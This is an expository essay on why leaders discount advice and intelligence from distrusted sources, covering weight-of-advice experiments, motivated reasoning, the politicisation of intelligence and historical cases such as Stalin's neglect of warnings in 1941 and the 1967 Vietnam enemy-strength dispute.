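In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams reported that a low-status source can be persuasive when he argues against his own interest. Students read a newspaper interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal had little success when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger courts,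 which would be bad for criminals like him. This fits the reasoning that makes a statement against interest strong evidence, and it shows that people can discriminate among a disreputable source's claims instead of rejecting them all.

### How much people discount anyone's advice

People give too little weight even to advice from strangers they have no reason to distrust. Any measure of distrust has to allow for this ordinary discount, which psychologists study by asking a participant for an estimate, showing her an adviser's estimate and letting her revise her own. They then calculate the *weight of advice*:

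weight of advice = distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to advice

One question in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a participant guesses 1905, learns that an adviser said 1830 and changes her answer to 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (completely adopted).

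The mean weight given to advice in Yaniv's experiment was also 0.27. Thirty students each answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, and 28 of them gave the advice less than half the weight on average. Each piece of advice was an estimate from another student, whom they knew only by a letter such as "K". Yaniv paid a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, so the students had a reason to use the advice well.

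The canal opened in 1869, so a participant who averaged 1905 and 1830 would have been almost exactly right. Averaging is rarely that accurate, but it tends to help because the errors in two independent estimates partly cancel. Equal weight is the right standard only if both people are equally reliable. *Context of advice* points out that many experiments provide expert advice, which should get more than equal weight.

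Yaniv suggests that people favour their own opinions because they know their own reasons but cannot see the adviser's. Consistent with this, participants who knew more about a subject discounted advice more heavily. They also gave less weight to advice that was further from their first estimate. A chief executive who knows her product well may therefore discount a rival department's memo because she can think of many reasons to launch and because its conclusion is so far from her own, and she might discount the same memo almost as much if it came from strangers.

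Later studies suggest that people ordinarily discount advice somewhat less. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), an early review put the weight of advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and a more recent one put it at 0.39. The more recent review, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality.

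Suppose an executive puts the chance of a serious fault at 10 per cent, and a department she thinks incompetent puts it at 60 per cent. If she behaves like the average participant, she moves 32 per cent of the way towards the department's estimate and ends at 26 per cent. With a neutral adviser, she would have ended at 28.5 per cent, so her low opinion of the department accounts for only 2.5 of the 34 points that still separate the two estimates.

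These averages probably understate the effect of hostility between factions. When a description suggests that an adviser gives poor advice, participants have reason to doubt his skill, but not to suspect that he wants them to fail. The comparison also combines experiments that differ in other ways.

People can discount an adviser's assessments more over time as the adviser's reputation worsens. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form an opinion of an adviser and then revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Kent's analysts lost credibility with each false alarm and would have had trouble winning it back with an equal number of accurate warnings.

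People can judge advisers fairly well if they later learn the right answers. But decision-makers often don't get this feedback. If they delay a launch, for example, they never learn what would have gone wrong. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) examined how people decide whom to trust without this feedback. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. They then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. Only half the volunteers learned whether their final answers were correct.

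Even without feedback, volunteers could tell more accurate advisers from less accurate ones. Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people trust advisers who agree with them, especially on questions where they already feel sure. Judging advisers this way works if both people are usually right and make their mistakes independently, but it leads people to underrate good advisers. If a manager is right 70 per cent of the time and her adviser 80 per cent, they will both be right in 56 per cent of cases and both wrong in 6 per cent, so they will agree in only 62 per cent. A manager who takes agreement as a measure of accuracy will think the adviser much worse than he is.

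Shared mistakes cause a more serious problem. An adviser who makes exactly the same errors as the manager will always agree with her and so seem perfect, even though he is right only 70 per cent of the time. When Pescetelli and Yeung made advisers' errors depend on the volunteers' own, trust became distorted as this rule predicts. If an executive and her product team overlook the same dangers, she could come to distrust a competent safety department in the same way, even without any prior hostility.

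Disagreement about one subject can also affect trust on another. In *Epistemic Spillovers*, Marks and colleagues (2019) let participants learn about other people's political opinions and their skill at sorting geometric shapes. The participants then chose whom to consult on the shape task, which paid them for correct answers. They wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better at the task, and preferred those people's advice even after seeing evidence that others were more skilled. The result held in two separate samples. This preference is hard to defend as caution about an adviser's motives, because politics had no bearing on the shapes and participants had seen how well each person did.

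*Trust is a two way street* (2025) proposes that people are more willing to follow an adviser who trusts them, even though the adviser's trust typically has nothing to do with whether the advice is accurate. A department that treats its chief executive as an adversary could therefore lose influence even if its tests are good.

### Politicians and officials

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) found similar problems among politicians, who have more practice at reading evidence. In the survey experiments reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, 954 Danish politicians interpreted figures comparing public and private service providers. They were more likely to misread figures that contradicted their existing views. The researchers expected additional evidence to reduce this bias, but it made prior attitudes more influential.

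Distrust of the source does not explain this result well. A politician who suspected that someone had manipulated the figures could still have identified which provider had the better results in them. Some may have ignored the figures and given their own opinion of the services, but they too would have failed to use the evidence.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how policymakers, practitioners and researchers in international development revised their estimates of a programme's effects after seeing results from academic studies. They worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

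Both experiments changed the content of the evidence rather than its author. They therefore support the view that officials resist unwelcome conclusions, but they do not measure how much officials discount a report because a rival wrote it. To measure that, researchers would have to give officials the same briefing under the name of either their own department or a competing one.

### Motivated reasoning or sincere distrust

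Druckman and McGrath (2019) question how much of the evidence for motivated reasoning demonstrates it. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, they consider people who read scientific evidence about global warming and do not change their minds. These people may be protecting a belief they like, or they may want to know the truth but sincerely doubt that the scientists are credible. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour.

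The manager distrusted the safety team, so he raised his estimate of danger only from 10 to 12 per cent. A manager who trusted the team but badly wanted to launch might also stop at 12 per cent.

The explanation affects what would change the manager's mind. Confirmation from an engineer he trusts should help if he sincerely distrusts the team, but if he dislikes the conclusion, he may find fault with the engineer too.

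A critic of Druckman and McGrath could reply that distrust may itself result from motivated reasoning, since people often start looking for faults in a source after it tells them something unwelcome. But a surprising claim can be a legitimate reason to trust its author less. To show bias convincingly, an experiment also has to rule out that explanation.

Even an experiment with all four of the chief executive's memos would not show why she accepts some and dismisses others. Suppose she dismisses the rival department's warning but accepts its endorsement of the launch. She may be accepting the news she likes, but someone who sincerely believed that the department exaggerates danger would react the same way, because they would treat its reassurance as strong evidence of safety.

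Experimenters could improve these studies by asking readers how reliable a source is before showing them its conclusion. Suppose a manager thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and says the team flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. A flag should then raise her estimate to 33 per cent. If she moves only to 12 per cent, the distrust she reported cannot explain her reaction. She may have reasoned badly for some other reason, so the experimenter should also check whether she responds fully when the same team reports that a model is safe.

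In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Michael Thaler found a way to remove the influence of prior beliefs. He asked Americans politically charged factual questions, and they answered each with a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. Each participant then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, without knowing whether its source always told the truth or always lied.

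Suppose a participant guesses 40 and thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower. She then receives a message saying that it is higher. Given her beliefs, a truthful source and a lying source were equally likely to send this message, so it gives her no reason to change her mind about whether the source is truthful. Participants nevertheless thought a message more likely to be true if it favoured their political party. Sincere distrust cannot easily explain this, because nothing they believed beforehand made the favourable message more plausible.

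Thaler's result shows that motivated reasoning can produce distrust, but not that distrust usually arises that way. His participants knew nothing about the source's history, whereas a chief executive may have good evidence of the rival department's habits from years of dealing with it.

Laboratory results are also an uncertain guide to high-stakes decisions. Yaniv's students could earn about 30 cents for each good answer. A leader who risks a disaster has far more reason to examine a warning carefully, but she may also have a reputation to defend and a plan she has already announced. These pressures could make her discount a distrusted source either less or more than a student would. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* studies game show contestants, who have somewhat more at stake than the students but, unlike a leader, do not have to manage the adviser's department afterwards.

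Leaders have options that participants in most experiments lack. They can question a memo's writers, ask for the underlying data or order another test, and any of these might correct an unjustified discount. They can also refuse to read the memo. Hovland and Weiss noted that their students were a captive audience and called for experiments in which people choose what to read. Students who received the Pravda article learned as much from it as others did from Oppenheimer's, but they might not have read it given a choice.

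## Politicised intelligence and how it differs from neglect

Unlike the participants in these experiments, leaders can also make analysts rewrite an assessment. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) distinguishes this from neglect. A leader who neglects intelligence leaves the analysts' text unchanged, while one who politicises it manipulates the text until it fits her policy. The chief executive neglects the rival department's memo if she leaves it in a drawer, but politicises it if she tells the department's head that next year's budget depends on a more optimistic version.

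Rovner also describes a failure he calls excessive harmony, in which leaders and analysts trust each other too much to ask hard questions. In 1973 Israel's leaders and its military intelligence service agreed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers and missiles, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Front-line commanders issued warnings as early as 24 September, but Israel took no steps towards mobilisation until 5 October, the day before both countries attacked.

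### Why leaders change what they could ignore

No law obliges a leader to follow or even read intelligence assessments, and pressing analysts to change one risks a scandal. Rovner argues that leaders still apply this pressure because they need the assessment to persuade other people.

Under his "oversell model", politicisation requires that a leader has publicly committed herself to a policy and faces at least one "critical constituency", a domestic group that can wreck the policy or end her career. This may be the voters, the legislature, her own party or a single-issue lobby. Retreating would make her look weak, so she tries to win over doubters by showing that the officials who know the facts agree with her. Intelligence agencies are especially persuasive allies because they hold secrets that outsiders cannot check. But analysts usually hedge their conclusions and record their disagreements,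 which doubters can quote, so the leader has a reason to press for a firmer text.

A chief executive can still change course if she has made no commitment, and she can quietly ignore a department's analysts if nobody opposes her. But suppose she has promised investors a December launch, and several directors want to stop it. Ignoring the analysts' memo no longer helps her, because the directors may ask what the analysts think.

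Politicisation therefore depends on the source's reputation. The executive may give the department's judgment no weight, but she relies on the directors to give it full weight. Directors who knew about the pressure should give the department's endorsement no more weight than a flag from a team that flags every model.

Rovner tested the model on six episodes. In 1964, for example, before the Johnson administration had firmly committed itself on Vietnam, it ignored unwelcome estimates. In 1967, when the administration was defending an increasingly bloody war, it forced the CIA to accept the military's figures. Distrust does not explain the change, because the president had a cold relationship with the CIA's director in 1964 but respected the director in 1967. But five of the six episodes ended in politicisation, so they provide little evidence about leaders who made a controversial commitment,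 met strong opposition and still left the analysts alone.

### The forms of politicisation

Direct manipulation of intelligence includes changing what analysts write and changing who the analysts are. In its crudest form, a leader or an aide presses analysts for a specific finding, which changes their report but leaves them in place. Rovner found few clear examples, partly because officials have good reason to cover their tracks. Appointing sympathetic people appears to be more common. The assessments then come from different people but still carry the same organisation's name. During the Second World War, the British armed forces tried and failed to fill the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed intelligence for the government, with officers who took a hawkish view of the Soviet Union.

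Indirect pressure changes what a source reports even when no one gives an order. Paul O'Neill, a former Treasury Secretary, said that a leader who announces how he wants to justify a decision he has already made is guaranteed to get one-sided information. Leaders can send the same signal by repeating questions. In an essay for FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, Rovner quotes a former CIA official who said that analysts who keep hearing "What about this?" begin to concentrate on what their political masters want to hear. Analysts who repeatedly meet a hostile reaction may also alter later reports to avoid another, according to the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, whose list of forms of politicisation appears in *On the Politicization of Intelligence* (Tomes, 2015).

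Such pressure can look like ordinary supervision. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent papers back for more work. He said the existing methods were sloppy, but some analysts suspected he would forward only hawkish conclusions.

A leader who quotes only the agreeable assessments discounts the others without changing them. Rovner classes this as neglect if she only needs one paper to support her decision, and as politicisation if she rejects the others to show analysts which conclusions are acceptable. Her opponents can be selective too. The American government historian Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, proposes a "third kind" of politicisation, in which people use intelligence as a proxy in a fight over policy. As a hypothesis, he suggests that critics of President George W. Bush may have requested the 2002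 estimate of Iraq's weapons to get evidence against the case for war.

Retaliation means removing the source of an assessment, or trying to. According to the political scientist Richard Betts, as summarised by Tomes, American officials tried in 2002 and 2003 to remove two specialists whose assessments of Cuba and Syria did not fit the administration's views. Even a failed attempt may work as indirect pressure by frightening colleagues into changing what they write.

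Analysts sometimes introduce the bias themselves, to please a leader or to obstruct one. The leader may have done nothing to influence them, and she would be right to discount their assessment if she could detect the bias. In the American Civil War, Allan Pinkerton, who ran intelligence for General George McClellan, gave his cautious commander ever higher estimates of the enemy's numbers. Pinkerton may have hoped to rise with McClellan, but his badly flawed method of counting could also explain the estimates. Warner gives the case of Yuri Andropov, who oversaw intelligence as head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and used it to help make policy as a member of the Politburo. In 1979 the KGB's intelligence on Afghanistan served his inclination to intervene there.

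### How close analysts should be to the people they advise

Kent's answer to such pressure was to keep analysts in a separate organisation, although he worried more about them being too far from policymakers than too close. Gates shared that concern, and as director of the CIA in 1992 he told its staff that if they ignored policymakers' interests, their work would become irrelevant to foreign policy. But he also told managers to encourage dissent and analysts to make sure that policy goals did not distort their work. Some of his listeners may have doubted him, because during his confirmation critics had accused him of politicising intelligence on the Soviet Union.

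Jervis contrasts confident presidents with analysts who dwell on ambiguity, which implies that the two will clash under any arrangement, even when both act in good faith. In Rovner's comparison, analysts are like scientists looking for the truth, while policymakers who need support are like lawyers looking for evidence for their case. An official who asks for more evidence to support her policy may just be doing her job, and an analyst who tells her there is little more is also doing his.

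Betts accepts that some politicisation is inevitable, and even useful if it only means bringing intelligence into political debate. He approves of presenting an assessment to address policymakers' concerns, but insists that their preferences must never determine its judgments. For example, a safety team could properly open its memo with the effect on the launch date, because the manager most wants to know that, but could not lower its estimate of the danger to save the date.

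A former intelligence official who reviewed Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence* for The American Interest thought that incentives inside the agencies encouraged analysts to keep their distance from policymakers. In his view, analysts were penalised heavily for seeming to have joined the policymakers' team, but much less for being irrelevant. He recalled that they too often answered questions that interested them or seemed safe, but that nobody in government was asking.

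If Rovner is right, keeping intelligence agencies at a distance from policymakers gives only limited protection against politicisation. British agencies work more closely with policymakers than American ones do, yet he found that leaders in both countries politicised estimates before the Iraq war. President Nixon kept the CIA at a distance, but his administration still pressed it for a more alarming estimate of Soviet missiles.

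### Whether distrust is the usual reason for ignoring intelligence

Betts argues that the typical problem at the highest levels of government is the failure to use intelligence, not its misuse. Distrust contributes to this failure. According to Rovner, conservative American politicians have long complained that the CIA is a liberal institution. Nixon thought it was full of liberals who wanted to sabotage his foreign policy. He stopped reading his daily intelligence summary and rarely met the agency's director.

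But Nixon might have neglected the CIA even if he had liked it. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were extremely confident in their own ability to interpret world events. Kissinger also had private sources, including secret talks with China whose content only a small circle knew.

Other leaders ignore assessments without any sign of hostility to the analysts who wrote them. When the Berlin Wall fell, officials in Washington followed events on CNN because the CIA could not keep up. In the autumn of 1941, the German general Erwin Rommel was so absorbed in planning his own offensive that he refused to acknowledge growing evidence of a British one. Rovner treats this as self-delusion, an example of people's general tendency, documented by Jervis, to reject information that conflicts with firm beliefs. New leaders in particular may have no time to learn what intelligence can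 offer.

These explanations predict different patterns:

- A leader who lacks time should neglect long papers from friends and rivals alike.
- A leader with better information should be able to say what it is, and should still consult the agency on subjects where she has none.
- A leader with firm beliefs should reject the same finding from someone she trusts.
- A leader who distrusts an agency should set aside its work on many subjects while reading work of similar quality from others.

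Nobody has counted how often each pattern occurs. Rovner thinks the extent of neglect cannot be measured, because that would mean searching for events that did not happen. Even insiders may not know a leader's reasons. When a subordinate asked Richard Helms, the CIA's director, why President Johnson had not adjusted his policy to new intelligence, Helms said he had no idea how any president decided, and that perhaps Johnson's daughter had been in favour. The evidence shows that distrust sometimes causes neglect, but it does not support the claim that distrust is the main reason leaders ignore intelligence.

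Sometimes a few leaders decide for everyone else to ignore an assessment. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its military intelligence analysts doubted the prospects of victory and the reliability of an allied militia. By one Israeli account that Rovner cites, the prime minister and the defence minister did their best to keep the head of military intelligence out of cabinet meetings.

### How suspicion can make analysis worse

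Rovner describes a loop in which leaders who fear sabotage look for the "right" answer, analysts see this as manipulation, and each side's reaction makes the other more suspicious. The loop could also damage the assessments, as the safety team example shows.

1. The manager suspects that the team wants to delay every launch. He meets each flag with hostile questions and stops inviting the team to planning meetings.
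2. The team may soften its findings to avoid these confrontations. Suppose it used to flag 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones, and now suppresses half of all its flags. It misses 55 out of 100 dangerous models instead of 10. If one model in ten is dangerous, the team's silence used to lower the chance of danger to 1.4 per cent, but now lowers it only to 6.4 per cent.
3. Or the team may report everything it finds but make more mistakes because it no longer sees the engineers' data. If it now flags 70 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones, a flag raises the chance of danger to 21 per cent instead of 33 per cent.
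4. The manager looks at the team's recent record and sees missed dangers or false alarms. He now has good grounds to give its reports less weight.

His original grounds concerned the team's motives, not its record. He is unlikely to notice that they have changed, because the poor record seems to confirm what he already believed.

The evidence is better for the separate steps than for the whole sequence. Lowenthal's list includes analysts who change their reports after hostile reactions. Kent warned of a "sickness of irresponsibility" among analysts who become convinced that nobody reads their work and stop trying to reach policymakers. Rovner argues in an essay for FPRI that an episode of politicisation can leave both sides suspicious for years and reduce the role of intelligence in later decisions.

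Nixon's quarrel with the CIA at first appears to follow the complete sequence. He blamed the agency for his defeat in the 1960 election because he suspected it of encouraging the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. By the time he took office he despised the agency, and some of its analysts barely hid their dislike of him. In 1970 he complained that analysts had slanted their reports on whether North Vietnam was moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville.

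Nixon was partly right. Warner relates that a CIA historian later interviewed participants and found that some had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House an excuse to extend the war into Cambodia. But the dispute over the port began in 1965, more than three years before Nixon became president, so his hostility cannot have started the bias.

To show that suspicion made analysis worse, an investigator would need to measure how accurate the analysts' assessments were before and after the leader turned hostile, and compare them with the work of analysts who covered similar subjects and kept the leader's trust. The explanation would fail in any case where the suspected analysts remained as accurate and candid as before, or where their work had begun to decline before the leader turned hostile.

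The sequence can also stop before it does much harm. The manager may keep inviting the team to meetings despite his doubts, or an outside test may show him that a flag he dismissed was correct. The team may refuse to soften its findings, especially if someone protects its members' jobs. Davis advises analysts to stand by any judgment that survives a thorough recheck.

### Accusations of politicisation

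An accusation of politicisation can get a bad assessment corrected, but it can also give someone an excuse not to read a good one. Betts calls "politicisation" a "fighting word", usually used to allege bad faith, and both sides use it against conclusions they dislike. He quotes Lowenthal's remark that the analysts who complain are sometimes just the losers in bureaucratic battles. On the other side, Davis recalls a senior official whose complaint would have ruled out any unwelcome assessment. The official said that analysts were making policy whenever they found a flaw in an administration initiative, because Congress could use the finding to refuse funds.

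Many complaints concern behaviour that Davis considers proper. An official may change the question, ask analysts to re-examine their assumptions or request another paper, even if she hopes the answer will support her. She acts improperly when she wants them to distort facts or judgments.

To establish whether leaders have interfered, Rovner first looks for documents showing that they pressed for certain findings. If no documents survive, he requires that several sources make the same accusation, that the analysts suddenly abandoned their normal methods, and that the final text hides gaps in the evidence or serious disagreements. An investigator could adapt these criteria to analysts whom a leader accuses of bias, by looking for messages about the policy the analysts wanted and for unexplained changes in their methods.

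Even a well-founded accusation of bias can serve as an excuse to ignore an assessment, so the accuser's next step also matters. Someone who wants a better assessment can identify the faulty passage, explain what an unbiased analyst would have written and read the revised version, while someone who wants an excuse can simply attack the analysts. President Bush's responses to two estimates illustrate the difference. After a pessimistic estimate of the prospects in Iraq leaked in 2004, he said that the CIA was "just guessing", and a spokesman called the analysts "pessimists and naysayers". In 2007 he wondered whether an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme had been written to influence policy, but he also objected that it presented valid evidence in a way that exaggerated Iran's restraint. The comparison is imperfect, because a brief public remark may leave out objections that he made in private.

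The manager could test his accusation of bias more strictly. He and the safety team would first agree on reviewers they both trust, then give them all the team's data, including the tests it left out of its memo, but not its conclusion. If the reviewers also find the model dangerous and he accuses them of bias too, he probably objects to the conclusion rather than the team.

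## Rival factions and competing estimates: four disputes from 1941 to 2003

Nixon and the CIA could each have named reasons for disliking the other, but rival camps can also form among people who have no grudges and want only to find the truth. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, showed how this can happen in a computer simulation. The simulated people are like doctors choosing between two pills. Everyone knows that the old pill works half the time. The new pill is better, but the doctors do not know this, and each starts with a random degree of belief in it. The simulation then repeats three steps:

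1. Each doctor gives a fixed number of patients the pill she thinks is better. Doctors who prefer the old pill therefore learn nothing about the new one from their own patients.
2. Every doctor reports her results to all the others.
3. Each doctor revises her belief in the new pill. She fully accepts her own results, but she trusts a colleague's results less the further that colleague's beliefs are from hers.

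A number called *m*, for mistrust, sets how quickly trust falls with distance:

confidence that a reported result really happened = 1 − m × distance × (1 − how probable the result seemed beforehand)

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a new pill is the better one. The pill cures 60 per cent of patients if it is better and 40 per cent if it is not. A colleague who is 90 per cent sure that it is better reports that it cured a patient. The distance between their beliefs is 0.5, and the doctor had put the probability of a cure at 48 per cent.

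| Mistrust (m) | Her confidence that the cure happened | Her new belief in the pill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% |
| 2 | 48% | 40% (no change) |
| 3 | 22% | 35% |

When m is 3, a colleague's favorable report on the pill lowers her opinion of it, because she now thinks the report is probably false. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version in which doctors ignore such reports instead of shifting their beliefs in the opposite direction, and lasting camps still formed.

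Under the formula, one doctor stops influencing another once the distance between them reaches 1/m. On a single question, two doctors can be at most 1 apart, so a permanent split requires m to be greater than 1. If every doctor trusts every other completely, the group always ends in agreement, but sometimes on the worse pill, because everyone has given up testing the new one.

Weatherall and O'Connor then gave the doctors a second, unrelated question, such as which of two diets is healthier, and measured the distance between doctors across both beliefs. Two doctors who disagree completely about both are 1.41 apart, so a lasting split becomes possible once m passes about 0.71. Splits become more common as mistrust rises, until almost every run ends with the group divided on both questions.

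The doctors' beliefs about pills and diets also become correlated. Two doctors who agree about diets give more weight to each other's results on pills, although diets have no bearing on pills. Their beliefs on both subjects therefore move together and away from those of doctors they no longer trust. Chance determines which opinion about pills is paired with which opinion about diets, so the pairing reflects no underlying philosophy. When mistrust is very high, four camps can form, one for each combination of beliefs.

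These camps make the group less accurate, because the doctors who wrongly prefer the old pill ignore the only people testing the new one. But a little mistrust slightly improved accuracy, probably because it slowed learning and kept groups from settling on an answer too early.

Weatherall and O'Connor wanted to find out how little it takes to produce factions, so they left out much of what divides real organisations. Their agents never lie, have no careers to protect and do not report to a superior. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that mistrust can help a community in which some members deliberately spread falsehoods. The result also depends on the rule for trust. If agents judged each other by the belief they shared most closely, a second question would give them another chance to find common ground.

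Departments can form similar camps because each has something to gain from a particular answer. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the American air force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and it usually gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the other agencies. A national estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 10 to 25, while the air force's dissent put it at about 50. The Soviet Union had only a handful. Air force officers may have sincerely believed their figure, because an organisation that trains people to prepare for the worst, and promotes those who do it well, may produce high estimates without anyone lying.

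### Stalin and the German attack of 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops and destroyed much of the air force on the ground. Steury (2006), reviewing a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy in *What Stalin Knew*, reports that by one count Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings from foreign governments and his own spies.

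The British prime minister, Winston Churchill, sent Stalin one of the best-known warnings. According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941), he told Stalin in a telegram of 3 April that Germany had been moving tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland, and had stopped because of a revolt in Serbia. Churchill knew this from decoded German messages. To protect that secret, he attributed the information to a trusted agent, so Stalin could not tell how good the evidence was. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, also held the message back for more than two weeks. In a second telegram, Churchill suggested that Stalin begin defensive preparations and look for allies.

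Stalin had good reason to distrust Churchill. Britain was losing the war and would benefit enormously if Germany and the Soviet Union fought each other, so Churchill might have warned of an attack whether or not Hitler was planning one. His prediction alone therefore deserved little weight. But he had also made a specific claim about tank divisions, which Soviet agents could check, and Britain's motives were not a reason to leave it unchecked.

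Stalin also rejected reports from his own services, which distrust of Britain explains less easily. About a week before the invasion, he received an intelligence report that the attack was imminent. According to the historian Kirill Anderson, in the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Stalin wrote on it that the agent was a "disinformer" and added an obscenity. Stalin's rejection led even Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, to doubt what his own agents had reported about the German plans. In a memoir translated in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Fitin recalls that he wondered for days after a conversation with Stalin, up to the morning of the invasion, whether the warning really was disinformation.

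Stalin's suspicion of disinformation was partly correct. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2018), his biographer Stephen Kotkin explains that Germany mixed obvious falsehoods into the intelligence that reached Moscow. Stalin recognised some of them and so doubted entire reports, including the accurate parts. Germany also spread two plausible explanations for the troops on his border. One was that they would attack British positions in the Middle East. The other was that Hitler would use them to blackmail Stalin into handing over territory such as Ukraine.

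British intelligence, which had no reason to protect Stalin's policy, also misread the troop movements. Gabriel Gorodetsky notes in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019) that until the end of May it too thought the German build-up was meant to put pressure on Stalin before negotiations. The warnings also contradicted one another. Anderson notes that they gave different dates for the attack, and that Soviet military intelligence itself described some of them as British provocations. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, likewise allows for inconsistencies in what Stalin received.

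The number 87 also makes the warnings sound more conclusive than they were to a reader who suspected a single deceiver. If the reports were independent and each was only 1.24 times as probable before an attack as otherwise, the same ratio as a flag had for the suspicious manager, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by more than 100 million. But suppose Stalin thought there was a 50 per cent chance that, if Hitler was not planning to attack, the British would arrange for all 87 reports to reach him anyway. Together, the reports would then only double the odds, raising a 20 per cent estimate to 33 per cent.

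This defence becomes weaker in the last weeks. Czak (2014), in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, found that by the beginning of June the reports from all three Soviet intelligence services had made the danger clear. A British deception also could not have produced the German flights over Soviet territory. German aircraft had flown deep into the country more than 200 times, according to an editor's introduction to TASS's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), an official Soviet statement published on 14 June. One plane that had to land was carrying photographic equipment.

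Stalin also made it dangerous to contradict him. Steury contrasts two heads of military intelligence. Ivan Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's expectations, and his career prospered. The reports Golikov gave Stalin therefore partly reflected Stalin's own opinions.

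Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not turn east before dealing with Britain, and this belief, strengthened by hope, explains his behaviour better than rivalry with a particular source. He dismissed warnings from a British prime minister and his own spies, yet he seems to have accepted Hitler's assurances. Murphy's book reproduces two letters in which Hitler promised on his honour not to attack, although historians may question whether they are genuine. If distrust of sources had guided Stalin, Hitler should have been among the first people he doubted.

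Stalin also had a practical reason to demand strong evidence. He feared that visible preparations might provoke the war he was trying to postpone, so acting on a false alarm was very risky. He took the long-term danger seriously enough to move large forces to the frontier, and disputed mainly the timing. Anderson finds it hard to say whether Stalin believed war would come later or merely hoped so. Czak thinks that even if the final warnings had convinced Stalin, it was probably too late to react without Germany noticing.

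### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

The American military command in Saigon measured progress in Vietnam partly by the size of the enemy's forces. Its commander, General William Westmoreland, hoped to reach a point where the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. In the summer of 1967, the command told reporters that the enemy had about 299,000 people. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied captured documents, thought the total was closer to 600,000.

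Adams and the command disagreed mostly about whom to count. The command's figure covered regular soldiers, supply troops, guerrillas and political organisers. The CIA also wanted to include a part-time village militia, and a draft national estimate that included it put the total at 420,000 to 431,000. The command objected that the militia was mostly old people, women and children with few weapons, and that Adams had extrapolated from too few documents. CIA analysts replied that militia members laid mines and booby traps, which caused a substantial share of American casualties.

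Both objections to the CIA's count deserved an answer. A commander planning a battle has little use for a total that includes unarmed villagers, and a few documents from one province may not represent the rest of the country. But the command also had a reason to resist a higher count that had nothing to do with accuracy. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington that the command had been projecting an image of success. He warned that reporters would seize on a higher total and draw gloomy conclusions.

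In September the CIA sent a team to Saigon under George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the agency's director, Richard Helms. Carver cabled Helms that the military officers seemed to be under orders not to let the total exceed 300,000. If he was right, the CIA was justified in discounting the command's figure, because the command would have reported about 300,000 even if the enemy had 500,000 people.

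Helms nevertheless accepted a compromise that gave the command most of what it wanted. The final estimate, of November 1967, counted 223,000 to 248,000 enemy troops. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately and gave no current figure for the militia. Adding the organisers back gave a total of 298,000 to 333,000, close to the figure the command had reported all along.

| | Number of people |
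|---|---|
| Military command's public figure, summer 1967 | About 299,000 |
| Draft estimate, with militia | 420,000–431,000 |
| Adams's own view | About 600,000 |
| Final estimate, troops only | 223,000–248,000 |
| Final estimate, troops and political organisers | 298,000–333,000 |

In late January 1968, the enemy attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The scale of the attack undermined the administration's claims of progress, and many people concluded that Adams had been right. But the attack did not settle the count, because an enemy force of either 300,000 or 600,000 could have supplied the roughly 80,000 people who took part. The CIA reopened the question and again argued for a much higher total, but the command did not accept it.

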